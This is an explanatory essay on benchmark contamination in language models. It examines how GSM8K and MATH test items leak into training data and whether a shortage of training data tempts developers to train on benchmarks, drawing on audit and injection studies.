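# Data scarcity and the temptation to train on benchmarks: how to choose a testbed for studying contamination

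## Benchmark contamination and the studies that look for it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The score matters only as evidence of a target skill, such as reasoning through a math problem or writing working code, and how well a benchmark measures that skill is always open to question. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand in for the target skill.

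Many benchmarks have a training split and a test split. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the customary rule that "anything goes" on the training split and the test split ranks the models. The rule exists because a test score is supposed to predict how a model will do on questions outside its training data. If that data includes the test questions, a model that recalls the answers can score as high as one that works them out, and no one can tell them apart from the score alone. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with the answer key.

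In practice, researchers put the test split on the internet for anyone to download, as the Max Planck essay points out, although under textbook statistics it should be kept locked away. Language models are pretrained on enormous scrapes of the internet and then fine-tuned on smaller, more selective datasets, so a test question can end up in the training data without anybody deliberately putting it there. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), web scraping is the most common route. Another route is through users, who paste benchmark questions into a chatbot whose developer may later train on the conversations.

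### GSM8K and MATH

Two mathematics benchmarks recur throughout research on contamination. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI paid people to write. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people. The four batches make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. The problems take between two and eight steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. The paper gives the splits in round numbers, 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing, but the test split has 1,319, the figure in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026).

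MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In one of the easier problems, the task is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. There is one all-yellow pair and there are six pairs of two different colors, so the answer is seven. Language models of the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Problems in both benchmarks come with a worked solution as well as a final answer, so they are useful for training models as well as testing them.

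By 2024, GSM8K and MATH were both standard benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, arguably the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024. The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's popular public ranking of models, included GSM8K, and the second included the most difficult MATH problems.

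### What counts as contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or their equivalents, in a model's training data, whether by accident or design. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, start from a narrower definition, in which evaluation data enters pretraining by mistake, but add that it can also enter during fine-tuning, even after a model has gone on sale. A definition that leaves out intent is more practical because outsiders can rarely establish whether contamination was deliberate.

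The simplest case is an exact copy, a training example that contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a semantic duplicate, a training example that is worded differently from a test item but shares its logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They call contamination by semantic duplicates soft contamination. Suppose the problem about Beth's cookies were in the test split, and the training data contained a problem about a florist who ties five bunches of two dozen roses and divides them among 20 vases. The nouns and most of the numbers differ, but the calculation is the same. Spiesberger and colleagues found a real example for MBPP, a benchmark of short coding exercises. One test item asks for a function that flattens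 a nested list, and the training text contained a differently written function that does this. Developers usually screen their data by looking for matching strings of text, but none of the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they had found.

The boundary between semantic duplicates and ordinary practice problems is not obvious. School textbooks are full of exercises on dozens and division, and few people would want to remove them all from training data. Spiesberger and colleagues use a broad definition of duplicates that includes training examples posing a more general problem than the test item, which some earlier definitions would leave out. Angulo and colleagues put reworded test items and familiar templates in separate categories. They set no threshold for templates, and instead ask evaluators to change the names and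 numbers in test items and report how much the score changes. Any estimate of how common contamination is therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

How much of a test item leaked also matters. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, distinguish an input leak, where only the question appears in the training data, from an input-output leak, where the answer appears too. A model trained on the question alone must still get the answer some other way. Cobbe and colleagues printed a sample problem that shows what the answer adds. Six people at a party share 36 sodas; three of them drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That leaves 14, but the printed solution counts three too many as drunk and arrives at 11. Scoring against that key would reward a model that had memorized the question and answer, and penalize one that did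 the arithmetic correctly.

Xu and colleagues use "leakage" more broadly than "contamination", to mean the presence of any benchmark item in the pretraining data, whether from the training or the test split. If the only benchmark data a developer used was the GSM8K training split, the model has leakage but not contamination. This difference is easy to miss in headlines about "leaked" training data.

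Gaming, which is distinct from contamination, means raising a benchmark score without a matching improvement in the target skill. A developer can game a benchmark without using any test items, for instance by drilling a model in the answer format that the scorer expects. An accidental leak can also inflate a score when nobody intended to game the benchmark.

### Three practices that are easy to confuse

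Developers are usually allowed to train on a benchmark's training split. OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had mixed material from the training splits of GSM8K and MATH into GPT-4's training data to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. This material made up a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI checked that the GSM8K test split was not included, and advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as falling between what a general model achieves from a few examples and what full tuning to the benchmark would produce. Few developers have been so explicit. Xu and colleagues accept the practice but object when developers don't disclose it, because readers who don't know which models were trained on GSM8K will compare their scores as if all the models had the same exposure to it.

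Training on a benchmark's test split breaks the rules, even when it is accidental. Xu and colleagues report that the training data of Aquila2-34B, an open Chinese model, accidentally included the entire GSM8K test split. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar mistake in Olmo 3, whose developers publish all of its training data. One of its datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since corrected the mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the copies because the data was public, and the same mistake in a closed model might never be discovered.

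Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues coined the term "training on the test task" for training a model on the kind of task a benchmark sets, without using its test items. A developer might add question-and-answer material to pretraining, or choose data sources that raise benchmark scores. Using the benchmark's training split is, strictly speaking, also a form of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues insist that training on the test task is not malpractice, though it can badly distort comparisons between models.

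### Audit studies and injection studies

Audit studies check existing models for contamination in one of two ways. If the training data is public, researchers can search it for benchmark items. Sainz and colleagues compiled a public database of such findings, which lists GSM8K and MATH among the benchmarks found in Proof-Pile-2, an open collection of mathematical and scientific text. When the data is secret, researchers have to infer its contents from the model's behavior. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems made to match GSM8K, and compared models' performance on the two. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the day showed little or no gap.

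Inference of this kind can be disputed, as a more recent audit shows. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH for four small open models, ranging from 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, against about 14.8% for a comparison model, Pythia-1.4B. The paper presents this as strong evidence that MATH and GSM8K were partly in the pretraining data of all four. That may be right, but Xu and colleagues warn that model size and training strategy also affect such measures, so it is hard to say how high a score must be before it proves contamination. The GSM8K result is more convincing than the MATH one because the paper adds a control. After a minimal change to the text of the questions, the contamination score fell to 0.0% for every model, whereas a model that was simply better at mathematics would have kept some of its advantage.

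In injection studies, researchers avoid the guesswork by adding benchmark items to the training data themselves, then measure what changes. An early example, *Data Contamination* (2022), planted test items with their answers in a pretraining corpus and compared the model's results on those items with its results on others drawn at random from the same source. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* trained a model on 660 questions from the GSM8K test split and held out the other 659. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of copies of the whole MATH test split in the pretraining data from zero to 3,162.

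This control makes injection studies less realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues had to pretrain a separate model for every dose and size, which is expensive, and their largest had only 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while an ordinary small open model has billions. An injection study can establish how a known quantity of leaked data affects a known model, but not whether any company's model contains such data. Some researchers therefore combine injection with a search of real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues first searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, then trained models on duplicates at roughly the rate they had found.

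Audits and injection studies both need a benchmark as a testbed. An audit needs items that could plausibly have leaked and something to compare them with, such as the benchmark's other split or a newly written counterpart. The requirements for an injection study are more practical. Schaeffer and colleagues chose MATH because it is comparatively large and comes with solutions and answers that a program can check. Xu and colleagues, who audited 31 models, wanted a widely used benchmark with both training and test splits. They also wanted one for which little other useful training data existed, reasoning that developers would then be more tempted to use the benchmark itself. They chose GSM8K and MATH.

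Does a shortage of training data make developers more likely to misuse a benchmark? If so, should researchers who study misuse look for it where data is scarce?

A testbed for detecting contamination and a benchmark for measuring ability have different requirements. To measure ability, Bean and colleagues want test items that represent the target skill fairly, with some kept private so that no model can have trained on them. A study of contamination instead needs public items that developers had the chance and some reason to train on. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but they think contamination has probably helped raise its scores over the years. They would add a held-out set and a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers recognize benchmark files and filter them out. Without these protections, GSM8K is a weaker measure of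 ability but a more promising place to look for contamination.

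## The three criteria and the argument from scarcity

In their April 2024 paper, Xu and colleagues give three criteria to explain their choice of GSM8K and MATH. A good testbed should have both a training split and a test split. Scores on it should be hard to improve, with few effective datasets available. It should also interest enough people that developers of popular models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, routinely report scores on it.

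An auditor needs both splits to make a comparison. Retraining a model without the benchmark would show what difference the benchmark made, but it would cost far too much, so the auditor compares the model's familiarity with the two splits instead. Because the same people wrote both in the same style, a model that is much more familiar with one split has probably trained on it.

Wide interest in a benchmark makes findings about its contamination matter, because a leak misleads people only if scores on the benchmark are reported. Wide interest also gives developers a reason to care about their scores. But people copy popular benchmarks all over the web, so their items presumably reach training data by accident more often than those of obscure benchmarks.

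An auditor can use the requirement that a benchmark be hard to improve on, with little data available, to decide where to look for leakage. Xu and colleagues justify it in one sentence: "This scarcity increases the temptation for developers to use benchmark data". They cite no evidence, and their audit could not have produced any, because both of their benchmarks test mathematics. To test the claim, they would have had to audit the same models on a benchmark for a skill with plenty of training data and check whether there was less leakage.

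### The argument, premise by premise

The claim is plausible all the same. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

- The developer wants a higher score on the benchmark.
- Other training data for the skill is missing or expensive.
- Training on the benchmark's own items raises the score.
- Using those items is unlikely to get the developer into trouble.

If all four hold, training on the benchmark is the easiest way to raise the score, and some developers will probably do it. The argument has to be revised or dropped if any of the four is false.

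*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) relies on developers not wanting a high score on it. It asks models to write short programs in five esoteric languages, which people design for amusement rather than use. They include Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like the script of a play. Very little code in these languages exists to train on. By Xu and colleagues' reasoning, that scarcity should tempt developers to train on the benchmark. Sharma and Chopra nevertheless call it contamination-resistant, because the languages have almost no commercial value and training on them would waste money. The two positions are compatible if scarcity tempts developers only when they want the score. If EsoLang-Bench scores became a standard part of model announcements, the same scarcity would start to tempt developers to train on the benchmark's problems and test cases,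 which are public.

Wanting a high benchmark score is also different from wanting the skill the benchmark tests. *MAmmoTH* (Yue, Qu and colleagues, 2023) compared several models on a range of mathematics tests, including WizardMath, which its developers had tuned on GSM8K and MATH data. The largest version of WizardMath scored 81.6% on GSM8K, against 56.8% for Llama 2, the model it was built on. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems like those in graduate admissions tests, it scored 20.0%, against 40.9% for Llama 2. A developer who cared about mathematics in general would have had good reason to hesitate before tuning a model this way.

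If other data is plentiful, the developer has an honest alternative to training on the benchmark, but the temptation remains. A training split is free and comes with worked solutions in the format the scorer requires, so a developer in a hurry might well add it to a large pile of other material. Plentiful data should reduce how much the benchmark adds to a score, but the size of that reduction has to be measured.

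Whether training on benchmark items raises a model's score depends on the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which Meta used the GSM8K and MATH training splits in annealing, a late stage of pretraining in which developers reduce the learning rate to zero while adding small amounts of high-quality data. The model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. The one with 405 billion barely improved, and Meta concluded that it reasoned well enough not to need such examples. Developers should therefore be most tempted to use training splits for small models, but a large model could still gain from a test split by memorizing answers to the questions it gets wrong.

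Xu and colleagues give several reasons to think that the risk of exposure is low. Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, and they can't inspect the weights of many of the strongest models. Developers may have reworded the items before training on them. There is also no fixed threshold for deciding that a result shows contamination. If detection became reliable, the argument from scarcity would fail for the test split, at least for developers with a reputation to lose, but it would hardly change for the training split, which developers are usually free to use. OpenAI announced its use of both training splits in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, so fear of exposure can't have mattered much there. The argument therefore explains the use of training splits better than the use of test splits.

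The argument from scarcity also leaves out accidents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *MathPile* a collection of mathematical text that they assembled for pretraining. While checking for contamination, they found a significant number of benchmark test questions in another public collection, *OpenWebMath* (2023). A developer who responded to the shortage honestly, by gathering more mathematics from the web, could have collected test questions by accident. Finding leaked items in a mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence that anyone trained on it deliberately.

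### Difficulty without scarcity, and scarcity without difficulty

Xu and colleagues' requirement combines two properties, difficulty and a lack of data, that don't always go together.

EsoLang-Bench comes close to combining scarce training data with easy tasks. The easiest problems require little more than adding two integers, and the top models solve all 80 problems when they can write in Python or JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2% with any prompting method Sharma and Chopra tried. On GitHub, the largest public host for code, they counted 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

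The example is imperfect because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. Their figures suggest that the awkwardness matters a good deal. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, although it has 125 repositories. The 11.2% came from Befunge-98, which has only 86.

MATH shows the reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2021 along with AMPS, 23 gigabytes of practice material. They took more than 100,000 of the AMPS exercises from the teaching website Khan Academy and generated about 5 million more with 100 scripts. A model with 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on AMPS performed about as well as one 130 times larger that had not. But the models that trained on AMPS still scored only between 5.4% and 6.9% on MATH.

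Xu and colleagues could reply that they asked for few *effective* datasets, and that AMPS wasn't effective. Its exercises drill standard techniques, while most MATH problems require something more inventive. That is fair, but it makes the criterion hard to apply, because nobody knows whether a dataset is effective until someone trains a model on it.

The distinction between difficulty and lack of data matters because they support different premises. Difficulty makes a high score more impressive, and so more worth having, but the benchmark's own items become more valuable as training data only when there are few alternatives.

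### Three meanings of scarcity

"Lack of data" is ambiguous too. It can mean that few public datasets exist for the skill, that the web contains few texts resembling the benchmark's items, or that new examples cost a lot to write. A skill can lack data in one sense but not in another.

The easiest way to check whether data is scarce is to count public datasets. *Exploring the Mystery of Influential Data for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ni, Gong et al., 2024) combines 11 datasets of mathematical reasoning, with about 4.3 million examples. This count can overstate the supply, since some of the datasets reuse the same questions. Licenses also limit the supply, so a company may face a shortage that an academic doesn't notice. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (Toshniwal, Moshkov et al., 2024) lists six earlier datasets that developers had used to tune mathematics models. Two were not public, and only one had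 a license permissive enough for unrestricted use.

Measuring how much similar text the web contains takes more work. Spiesberger and colleagues converted Olmo 3's training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts are alike. They found the nearest matches to each benchmark item and had a language model judge which were semantic duplicates. Every item in MBPP had duplicates, as did 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. They found none for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, though they had searched only 1% of the pretraining text. By this measure, MuSR is short of data, unlike MBPP.

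The judging step is essential. *TinyGSM* (2023), which describes a large set of machine-written school problems, reports that the embeddings tested grouped questions mostly by topic rather than by the structure of the calculation. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the non-duplicate texts nearest to MuSR's items, and its score barely changed. Cruder counts therefore need careful interpretation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports 35.5 million mathematical web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That count rules out a shortage of mathematical text, but it gives little indication of how many pages would help a model with a problem about cookies.

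The natural way to measure how hard data is to produce is by the effort needed for one usable example. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, note that writing mathematics questions takes well-educated teachers, so adding more by hand is slow. They used GPT-3.5 to reword existing questions instead. For solutions, a convenient unit is the number of attempts a model needs. Toshniwal and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model, attempt each GSM8K training question 128 times, and it solved 99.1% of the questions at least once. On MATH, it solved only 80.1% with 224 attempts per question. New solutions for MATH therefore took more attempts than new solutions for GSM8K, and for the hardest problems Mixtral produced none.

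### Mathematics training data in April 2024

When Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K in 2021, good math word problems were scarce. The largest English-language alternative they discuss, AQuA-RAT, had 100,000 problems, but many followed the same templates and the written solutions were poor. A corrected subset still had inconsistencies in about 30% of its data. ASDiv was better made but had only 2,300 problems. They estimated that the largest GPT-3 model would need at least 100 times more training data than GSM8K offered, or about 750,000 problems, to solve 80% of the test problems.

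By April 2024, researchers had described several collections at least that large and released most of them. The table gives collection sizes in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

| Collection | Date | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathInstruct, from Yue and colleagues | September 2023 | 260,000 examples | 13 datasets, including GSM8K and MATH |
| MetaMathQA, from Yu and colleagues | September 2023 | 395,000 examples | GSM8K and MATH training splits |
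| *OpenWebMath* | October 2023 | 14.7 billion tokens | Web pages |
| MathPile, from Wang and colleagues | December 2023 | 9.5 billion tokens | Mostly scientific papers |
| *TinyGSM* | December 2023 | 11.0 million questions | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct-1, from Toshniwal and colleagues | February 2024 | 1.8 million solutions | GSM8K and MATH training splits |
| *DeepSeekMath* | February 2024 | 120 billion tokens | Web pages |

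Much of the data that makes mathematics look like one of the better-supplied skills in these figures came from the benchmarks themselves, so it contains few independent questions. The 1.8 million solutions in OpenMathInstruct-1 answer only 14,447 different questions, all from the GSM8K and MATH training splits. Yu and colleagues started from the same two splits. They generated new solutions to the original questions, reworded the questions, and made others by hiding a number and asking for its value. They found that adding more solutions to the same questions soon stopped helping, while adding rewritten questions kept raising the GSM8K score.

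This complicates the argument from scarcity, which treats benchmark items and other training data as alternatives. A developer who downloaded MetaMathQA or MathInstruct in early 2024 got material from both training splits, whether or not they wanted it. If an audit found signs that the model had trained on those splits, it would not show whether the developer had sought out the benchmarks.

In April 2024, MATH more or less met the criterion, but the case for GSM8K is weaker. The best model that Ni and colleagues trained, with 7 billion parameters, solved only 48.8% of the MATH test problems, and they found that adding more mathematical data still helped. On GSM8K, GPT-4 had scored 92.0% a year earlier, with some help from the training split, and an open model from Toshniwal and colleagues had reached 84.6%. *TinyGSM* had taken even small models past 80%, the level that Cobbe and colleagues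 thought would require 100 times more data. Anyone with access to GPT-3.5 could produce millions of grade-school problems.

GPT-4 is the clearest case of a leading developer judging these training splits worth using, but it is less clear that scarcity was the reason. OpenAI had paid for GSM8K and could presumably have paid for more problems. It also held back part of the two benchmarks' training data, which doesn't suggest a severe shortage. Perhaps it used the splits because they were good and already available.

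Scarcity should be judged at the time developers trained their models, which helps the case made by Xu and colleagues. Many of the 31 models in the audit, including the Qwen, Aquila2 and Baichuan 2 families, date from 2023. MetaMathQA and MathInstruct did not appear until September of that year, and *TinyGSM* not until December. For the 2023 models, even GSM8K fits the criterion fairly well.

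## What a leaked item is worth when other training data is scarce

Scarcity makes a benchmark more tempting to train on only if training on its items raises the score more when a developer has little other data. Whether it does depends on how the items help. A model may recall an item when it reappears in the test, or it may learn something from the item that helps with others.

### Recall and learning

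Suppose a model has trained on some of a benchmark's test items, and let *s* be the share it has seen. The overall gain in its score is then

*G* = *s* × (gain on seen items) + (1 − *s*) × (gain on unseen items)

If the model has seen half of the test and gains 30 points on that half and 6 on the other, its overall score rises by 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 6 = 18 points.

The gain on unseen items has to come from learning, since the model has no answers to recall. The gain on seen items combines learning and recall, because anything general the model learns also helps with those items. Subtracting the unseen gain from the seen gain gives a rough estimate of recall, which is 24 points in this example.

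A model can recall the answer to a leaked word problem whether it has trained on ten other problems or ten million. Learning from leaked items should help less as legitimate data grows, because the model will already know most of what those items could teach it.

Scarcity should matter most when a developer uses only the training split, because *s* is then zero and the whole gain comes from learning. A developer who trains on the test split can raise the model's score through recall however much other data exists, at least until the model would get nearly everything right without it. A model that would already score 95% can gain at most five points.

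### How fast the value of extra examples falls

The value of a leaked item could fall steeply as the amount of other training data grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error rate is proportional to *n*^(−0.3), where *n* is the number of training examples, and that a developer adds 1,000 benchmark items, each worth as much as any other example. If the developer started with 1,000 examples, *n* doubles and the error rate falls to 2^(−0.3), or about 81%, of what it was. If the developer started with a million, *n* grows by 0.1% and the error rate falls by only about 0.03%.

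| Other examples | Total with the benchmark | Cut in error (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 0.03% |

The difference is even larger when measured in points of score, because the model with more data has less error to cut. If the first model started with an error rate of 50%, the benchmark items would add about nine points to its score. On the same curve, the model with a million examples would start with an error rate of about 6%, and the items would add about 0.002 points.

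Error does follow curves of this shape. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models on larger and larger portions of the same datasets in four fields and found a power law in each. The exponent was close to −0.3 for speech recognition, image classification, and a translation model of fixed size. Studies of fine-tuning find similar curves. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) fits the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with the formula A/D^β + E, where D is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is a floor that more data can't lower. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.318 for models fine-tuned on labeled reviews.

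The curve flattens at both ends. With very little data, a model may do no better than guessing. The image models that Hestness and colleagues trained stayed at that level until they had roughly 25 pictures of each kind of object. A few leaked benchmark items might therefore not help a model that has almost no other training data. At the other end, the error levels off at the floor, which comes partly from mislabeled examples and questions with no certain answer. On the curve fitted in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, going from 1,000 reviews to 2,000 would cut the error by about 7%. Without the floor, the same exponent would cut it by 20%.

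The exponent also varies between tasks. For language models, Hestness and colleagues found values of only −0.06 to −0.09. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used only the statistics of the text to predict exponents of 0.185 for simple machine-written stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and their trained models matched the predictions. With an exponent of 0.141, doubling the data would remove about 9% of the loss above the floor instead of 19%. But a shallower curve lowers every row of the table by a similar proportion, so the items would still be worth over 600 times as much next to 1,000 other examples as next to a million.

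A bigger difficulty is that most of these curves describe loss, while developers advertise benchmark scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict task scores from pretraining loss and found that a linear scaling law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. The curves support the claim that extra examples lose value, but we can't use them to forecast how many points training on GSM8K's training split would add to a particular model's score.

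It is also unclear what should count as other data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) counts examples from other domains as a partial substitute for examples from the target domain. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that post-training has no single scaling law, partly because the size of the base model matters as well as the amount of data, and because researchers can count data in examples or in tokens. A developer with no word problems to fine-tune on may still be starting from a model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, and such a model is already some way along the curve.

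Benchmark items are probably worth more than they are in the example, because they match the test in style, difficulty and answer format, which few other training examples do. Measuring that advantage requires experiments.

### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the gains on seen and unseen items separately. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on one half, and tested it on both. The benchmarks were the murder mysteries from MuSR (250 items), ZebraLogic (1,000) and MBPP (427). Because Olmo 3 Instruct doesn't reason at length by default, they had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, write step-by-step reasoning for each training item. The training items were exact copies of the test items in some runs and semantic duplicates made for the study in others.

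| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

In the table, the semantic duplicates of MuSR are new stories written around the original facts, those of ZebraLogic are paraphrased puzzles, and those of MBPP are reworded tasks with different Python solutions.

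On MuSR, exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 21.9 points and on the unseen half by 21.3, so by the subtraction above, recall accounts for less than a point. Semantic duplicates raised scores just as much, even when Spiesberger and colleagues also changed all the facts about the innocent suspect, so the stories' original wording contributed almost nothing. On MBPP, exact copies raised the seen half by 16.6 points and the unseen half by 2.4, so most of the gain was recall. ZebraLogic falls between them, with gains of 11.5 and 6.5 points.

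The semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic were almost useless. Together, reordering the clues, changing the categories (from colors to shapes, for instance) and rewording the text lowered the score to about 28% on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that so many changes made the training puzzles, and the reasoning written for them, too different from the real test.

A gain on unseen items could mean that the model improved at the target skill or only at the benchmark. To tell these apart, Spiesberger and colleagues also tested the model on a control benchmark for each skill. They call a gain "shallow generalization" when it extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

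The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. The model scored 28.3% on it before training and 27.7% after training on exact copies of MuSR items. The lack of improvement could reflect shallow generalization, but random guessing would score about 24%, so TrueDetective may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The score on ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, also stayed flat at about 50%, but ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and practice on logic puzzles is unlikely to help much with those.

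MBPP had the best control, HumanEval, which also asks for short Python functions. The model initially scored 55.3% on HumanEval. Training on exact copies of MBPP items lowered that score to 49.2%, but training on semantic duplicates raised it to 67.0%, and a gain on the control is not shallow generalization. The evidence for shallow generalization is therefore suggestive on MuSR, weak on ZebraLogic and mixed on MBPP.

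### Does scarcity explain the difference?

These results could be read as confirming the argument from scarcity. Scores on unseen MuSR items rose by 21.3 points, and Spiesberger and colleagues had found no semantic duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's training data. They had found many for MBPP, where the gain was 2.4 points. This is the contrast we would expect from the table of error cuts.

MuSR's items are more alike than MBPP's. A program generated each murder mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects, including their means, motive, opportunity and some suspicious details. After 125 worked examples, a model could learn how these puzzles work and use that on the other 125. Training on an MBPP exercise about flattening a list would help less with exercises on other topics. If a benchmark's items share a strong template, training on some of them would produce large gains on the unseen ones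 whether or not other data was scarce, unless the model had already learned the template elsewhere.

The results for semantic duplicates of MBPP also fit poorly with the scarcity reading. If Olmo 3's training data had already taught it everything MBPP could teach, reworded versions of the exercises should have been as useless as exact copies. Instead, they raised scores on the unseen half of MBPP by 7.2 points and on HumanEval by 11.7. Perhaps the rewording forced the model to learn from the exercises, whereas exact copies encouraged it to memorize them. The 7.2-point gain might also be partly noise, because each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

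Prior exposure also complicates the comparison. Olmo 3's training data already contained many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles. That could have reduced the gain, because the model had already learned from them, or increased it, if fine-tuning helped the model recall answers it had partly forgotten. MBPP has the same problem to a lesser degree. MuSR is the only one of the three for which the search found no earlier exposure, but it is also the only one with a strong template and no known supply of similar data. Three benchmarks are too few to separate these explanations.

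A cleaner test would keep the benchmark fixed, vary the amount of other data, and add the same items each time. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) does part of this by comparing three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks. The version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks, the average was 53.3%, and with 1.2 million clean examples it was 61.2%. The leaked items were worth much more than a few thousand extra clean examples, but less than a million. The paper has no version trained on both the 1.2 million examples and the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much the leaked items would still add when other data is plentiful.

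### A more realistic mixture

In the experiments with half of a benchmark, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on benchmark material. Developers normally mix many kinds of examples, so the researchers ran a second experiment with a more realistic mixture. From their search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. To apply that rate to MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 clean fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. They then trained three base models on the clean and contaminated sets for ten passes over the data.

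On unseen MuSR items, the contaminated models outscored the clean ones by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. On seen items, they led by 13.2 to 16.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning something about MuSR in general, as in the first experiment.

The Olmo result is the least secure. Halfway through training, the clean and contaminated models were level on unseen items, and part of the final gap came from the clean model falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results are more convincing, since both clean versions improved on their starting scores and the contaminated versions still beat them. The contaminated Qwen3 model also improved a little on TrueDetective, so its gain may not have been entirely shallow.

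The mixture is realistic for each item but less realistic for the benchmark as a whole, because all 125 items had duplicates at once and one training example in 20 was a MuSR mystery. The experiment shows what could happen if MuSR became as heavily duplicated as MBPP already is.

### Dose and dilution

During pretraining, a leaked test item is a much smaller share of the training text, and recall depends heavily on repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained models with copies of the MATH test split, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models up to about 10 copies, then jumped to the ceiling at around 100. The split contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest.

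All of that gain came from recall. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, no model scored above 0.04%. Models this small can't do competition mathematics, and training on the solutions hundreds of times didn't teach them to, so the learning half of the formula didn't apply.

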